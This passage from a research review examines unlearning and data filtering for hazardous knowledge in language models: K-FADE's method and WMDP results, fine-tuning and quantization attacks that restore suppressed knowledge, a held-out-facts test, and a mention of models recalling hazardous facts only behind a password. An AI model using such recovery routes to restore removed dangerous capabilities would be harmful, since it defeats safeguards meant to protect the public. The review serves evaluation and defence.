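These papers are sometimes close to the 2022 proof in subject, but they don't build on it. Bogen and colleagues discuss ununlearning and cite the verification protocol by Eisenhofer's team. They don't cite the proof, although two of its four authors are among Bogen's co-authors. Barez and colleagues don't cite it either, though they do cite the work on in-context learning that Thudi co-wrote. Their doubts about removing capabilities are based on how models generalise and combine knowledge, and would hold even if forging were impossible.

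The proof does appear in a legal article about privacy, *Forget Me Not?* by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026). The article proposes that companies use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant deletion requests and cheaper filters for everyday use. Certified methods guarantee mathematically that the result is close to retraining. The article quotes the 2022 conclusion about auditable claims to support its proposal, which is a reasonable use of it.

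Other citations in the article are less reliable. The article says that an auditor who has versions of a SISA model from before and after a deletion can tell, better than chance, whether the company deleted the record. It cites a sentence from the 2022 paper about checking whether a training log is plausible. That sentence describes proof-of-learning, and Thudi and colleagues go on to argue that a plausible log does not establish unlearning.

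Hutson and colleagues also quote the 2022 paper as saying that certified methods have "the advantage of providing rigorous guarantees at the model level". They leave out the rest of the sentence, which says that someone must also verify that the company used the certified algorithm. They cite the same paper for the finding that attackers can often tell whether a "forgotten" example was in the training data, but the paper contains no such experiment. They also credit *UnUnlearning* with showing that attackers can recover deleted text and extract data hidden by filters, although it reports no experiments.

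## How well removal methods work, and what can be checked

In 2026, Thudi and Papernot returned to unlearning with K-FADE, a removal method they developed with McKinney and other colleagues, mainly for output suppression. K-FADE takes a few calculated steps, whereas most earlier methods take many small training steps. Those small steps push the model away from the forget set and pull it back towards its old behaviour on small samples of the retain set, and developers have to balance the push and pull by trial and error.

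### How K-FADE works

Each step is

new parameters = θ + η G⁻¹ ∇L_F(θ)

L_F goes up as the content of the forget set becomes less likely, ∇L_F is its gradient, and η sets the step length. Without G⁻¹, the step would follow the direction that raises L_F fastest, whatever that did to the rest of the model. The curvature matrix G measures how strongly parameter changes affect the outputs on the retain set. For a small change δ, the KL divergence from the original outputs is about

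½ δᵀGδ

Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of G gives the direction that raises L_F most for a given amount of disturbance.

Suppose a model has two parameters, L_F rises by 1 for each unit increase in either, and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Increasing both parameters by 1 raises L_F by 2 and produces a KL divergence of 50.5. K-FADE would move the first parameter by 0.01 for every 1 it moves the second. Moving them by 0.01 and 1 raises L_F by 1.01 and produces a KL divergence of 0.505. That is about half the gain with a hundredth of the KL divergence.

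For a model with seven billion parameters, G would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. K-FADE therefore uses K-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately and describes it with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with two million. The approximation can summarise thousands of retain passages, so each step takes all of them into account.

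McKinney's team tested K-FADE on Zephyr-7B, using a single graphics processor. They took four steps on biology papers and four on cybersecurity texts, changing parts of only four layers. They compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, which trains the model towards harmless answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word) on 30,000 everyday instructions.

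| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Change in other outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 0.029 |

All three methods bring WMDP scores close to the 25% that guessing would give, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. K-FADE changes other outputs less than the other two do, but a model treated with it still produces gibberish on some texts about cell biology, virology and genetics, many of which are presumably harmless.

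### Further training brings the knowledge back

Nearly all of the biology score returned when McKinney's team trained the edited models for another 200 steps, with eight passages per step. For RMU and ELM, training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original score. K-FADE was more resistant to training on Wikipedia text, but not to training on harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set.

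A model can't have learned much virology from 1,600 Wikipedia passages, so RMU and ELM must have left most of the knowledge in the parameters. The evidence about K-FADE is a little weaker because the model could have learned some of the answers from the biology papers, but 200 steps is very little training for such a large gain.

The developer can partly repair the damage by adding the original edit again:

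repaired parameters = further-trained parameters + (unlearned parameters − original parameters)

Reapplying the edit after fine-tuning lowered the biology score again, even for models that had trained on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's edit than with those of the other methods. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers could do this before anyone used the result. It doesn't help once people can download the parameters, because a malicious user would leave the edit out, so McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defence for open-weight models.

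### How K-FADE relates to the 2022 proof

The 2022 paper rejected definitions of unlearning that compare an edited model's parameters with those of a retrained one. The 2026 paper, which Thudi co-wrote, presents an approximate method. This is consistent with his earlier position because the 2026 paper mainly aims to suppress outputs and excludes the case of people who withdraw their data. It offers no formal guarantees. A footnote cites the 2022 paper for the claim that nobody can generally determine whether a model was trained on a particular input.

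The rejected definition, under which the model should match one that never saw the data, remains a secondary aim. McKinney's team also tested K-FADE on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The benchmark compares this model with one that never saw those facts, using a statistical test on how much more probability each model gives to right answers than to wrong ones. A p-value near 1 means the test found no difference. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, K-FADE had a p-value of 0.85, while SimNPO, a strong earlier method, had one of 0.02.

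But the retrained model's answers and the K-FADE model's answers can be easy to tell apart. When asked about the genre of one forgotten author, the retrained model invented a plausible answer (horror), while the K-FADE model repeated fragments of her name. The high p-value shows only that the models match on one statistic. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that K-FADE makes the model much less fluent on forgotten material.

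They also call driving a model towards random guessing on tests like WMDP, the main benchmark, "a poor proxy for LLM unlearning quality". They want future benchmarks to measure side effects and whether the removal withstands limited further training.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

Relearning tests are hard to interpret when the new training data might contain the answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that avoids this problem.

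They define removal using a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the fact if the edited parameters would not differ predictably had the other answer been true. This means that the mutual information between the edited parameters and the answer is zero. The definition concerns what the parameters contain, so it doesn't matter which documents taught the model the date.

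To test whether a method removed knowledge, Deeb and Roger collect facts that the model should have lost and that can't be inferred from one another. They train the edited model on 628 of these facts and test it on 157 others. The training should not improve the model's answers on the held-out facts if the method removed the knowledge. But if the method only made the model less likely to give the answers, training on some facts may reverse that effect for all of them.

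They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three methods, including RMU, and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of historical events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After the extra training, the edited models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training, so most of the knowledge was still there. The share that survived could be below 88%, because guessing contributes to both scores. For example, if the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, an edited model with 88% of that accuracy would score about 57%, which is roughly 80% of the original's margin over chance.

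As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, which no model could have learned beforehand. Training on some of these birth years raised a model's score on the others to 31.2% at most, so the procedure itself adds very little knowledge of the birth years left out of training.

When they first taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods resisted recovery much better, keeping it below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to reverse. If so, good results on TOFU, where the facts also come from fine-tuning, are weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

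Roger's post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), concludes that current techniques are much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information. The test can show that knowledge remains, but passing it does not prove removal. A method might pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the rest. A comment under the post raises a more worrying possibility, that the model recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. That would matter most to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. The test also needs separate facts, so it doesn't work for broad skills such as programming.

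### Knowledge that returns without further training

Two papers from 2026 found that suppressed knowledge can come back even without further training. The first concerns quantization, which developers use to make models smaller and cheaper to run. 4-bit quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 values. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculate in *Forgetting That Sticks* that typical unlearning changes each parameter of an eight-billion-parameter model by about 0.000002, while the allowed values are at least 0.0008 apart, so rounding erases most of the edit.

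The paper tests six removal methods on WMDP biology. Where a method had clearly lowered accuracy, compressing the model partly restored it, by up to 5 percentage points according to the abstract and 6 to 7 according to the introduction. The methods whose effects survived compression had usually done little, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on average. It seems that anyone who checks a model should test the compressed version that people will use.

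Sadhu and colleagues propose a method, MANSU, that finds the parts of the network that contribute most to the hazardous answers, edits only those, and enlarges each edit until it survives rounding. They also propose a check on how much these parts still contribute after unlearning. A score near 0 means the original mechanism is intact, and a score near 1 or above means it has broken down. However, editing a random selection of the same size still scored 0.74, compared with 1.14 for the chosen parts. A high score can therefore come from general damage, and the researchers say it doesn't certify erasure by itself.

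The second paper, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), found that private information can be recovered directly from the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. An auditor who reads only the model's answers would miss this.

### Leaving out whole documents

Data filtering avoids the problem of removal by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their simplest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

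On all the WMDP biology questions, the strictest filter lowered the score from 52.8% to 39.9%, compared with 30.1% for K-FADE. These scores can overstate how much biology a model knows, because some questions can be answered without that knowledge. O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other models also answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question. With these 405 questions removed, the filtered model scored about 35%, against 43% for the unfiltered one. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered model scored 24%, which is no better than chance. Average scores on general tests hardly changed.

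This casts doubt on the very low scores of edited models. A model that knew no virology but was good at multiple-choice tests should still score well above 25% on the full benchmark. Neither paper makes this comparison, but a score of 30% suggests that K-FADE and RMU disrupt how the model handles biology questions in general, including its ability to guess well. One would expect this from suppression, and it supports McKinney's criticism of near-chance scores.

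Filtered models also resist further training much better. Training on Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the WMDP biology papers, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Such training has to teach a filtered model the material rather than merely uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not a lot, since someone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They think good training data on truly dangerous subjects would be harder to obtain.

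The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, which is experimental support for ununlearning. O'Brien's team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The test was easy, though, because the prompt contained the answer. The team also point out that a user who can find such a text with a search tool could read it without the model's help.

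Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood further training and helpful prompts used together.

The models in these experiments were weak even for their size, and the tests consisted only of multiple-choice questions about biology. Filtering also seems less useful for preventing behaviour that needs no precise knowledge, such as writing insults.

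### Leaving out individual tokens

When an article contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the dangerous paragraph with it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

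They tried two versions. In loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never processes it.

An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token filtering after about one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

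Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. This is encouraging because Roger had worried that a large model might infer the missing facts from the remaining data, and that experiments on small models would not reliably predict results on large ones. But 1.8 billion parameters is still very small, and medicine may be easier to separate from biology than weapons knowledge is.

### What an auditor could inspect

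The methods support different claims about a model, and each gives an auditor different things to examine.

| Method | Claim it supports | What an auditor could inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-FADE | The model can't do the task, but only for the prompts tested and while nobody trains it further | The original and edited parameters, the forget and retain sets, and a repeat of the eight steps |
| MANSU | The knowledge is not in the parameters, on partial evidence | The same, plus the compressed model and the change in the parts responsible for the answers |
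| Document filtering | The developer did not train on the documents the filter caught; the parameters contain much less of the knowledge | The filter, samples of the data before and after, and records of the training run |
| Token filtering | As above, for individual tokens | The same, plus the label on each token and the way training treated it |

K-FADE is unusually easy to audit as a procedure because repeating its eight steps takes far less computation than repeating a language model's training. But a successful audit would prove only that the developer applied K-FADE, and the relearning results show that this is little evidence of what knowledge remains in the parameters. The held-out-facts test gives better evidence of that, and it requires the parameters, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, but no training log.

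Filtering fits the 2022 standard best, because a claim to have filtered the data is a claim about a procedure. An auditor can run the filter on documents whose subject is already known. In such a test, the *Deep Ignorance* word list caught about 98% of the documents on hazardous topics, although around half of what it flagged was harmless. With token filtering, the auditor would also need to know which version the developer used. In the version called loss masking, the medical tokens still influence what the model learns about the words around them, so "we did not train on this text" would be only partly true.

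It is harder to show that the training run used the filtered data. A training log is some evidence, but an auditor who could repeat only a sample of its steps might miss a short period of training on hazardous text. The developer would also have to account for any data it used later, such as in fine-tuning.

Capability tests can fill part of this gap. If a supposedly filtered model reproduces many hazardous facts that nobody could guess, either the filter failed or the developer did not use it as described. Either way, an auditor can conclude that the model contains more hazardous knowledge than the developer says.

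Outsiders have had little information to check so far. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.
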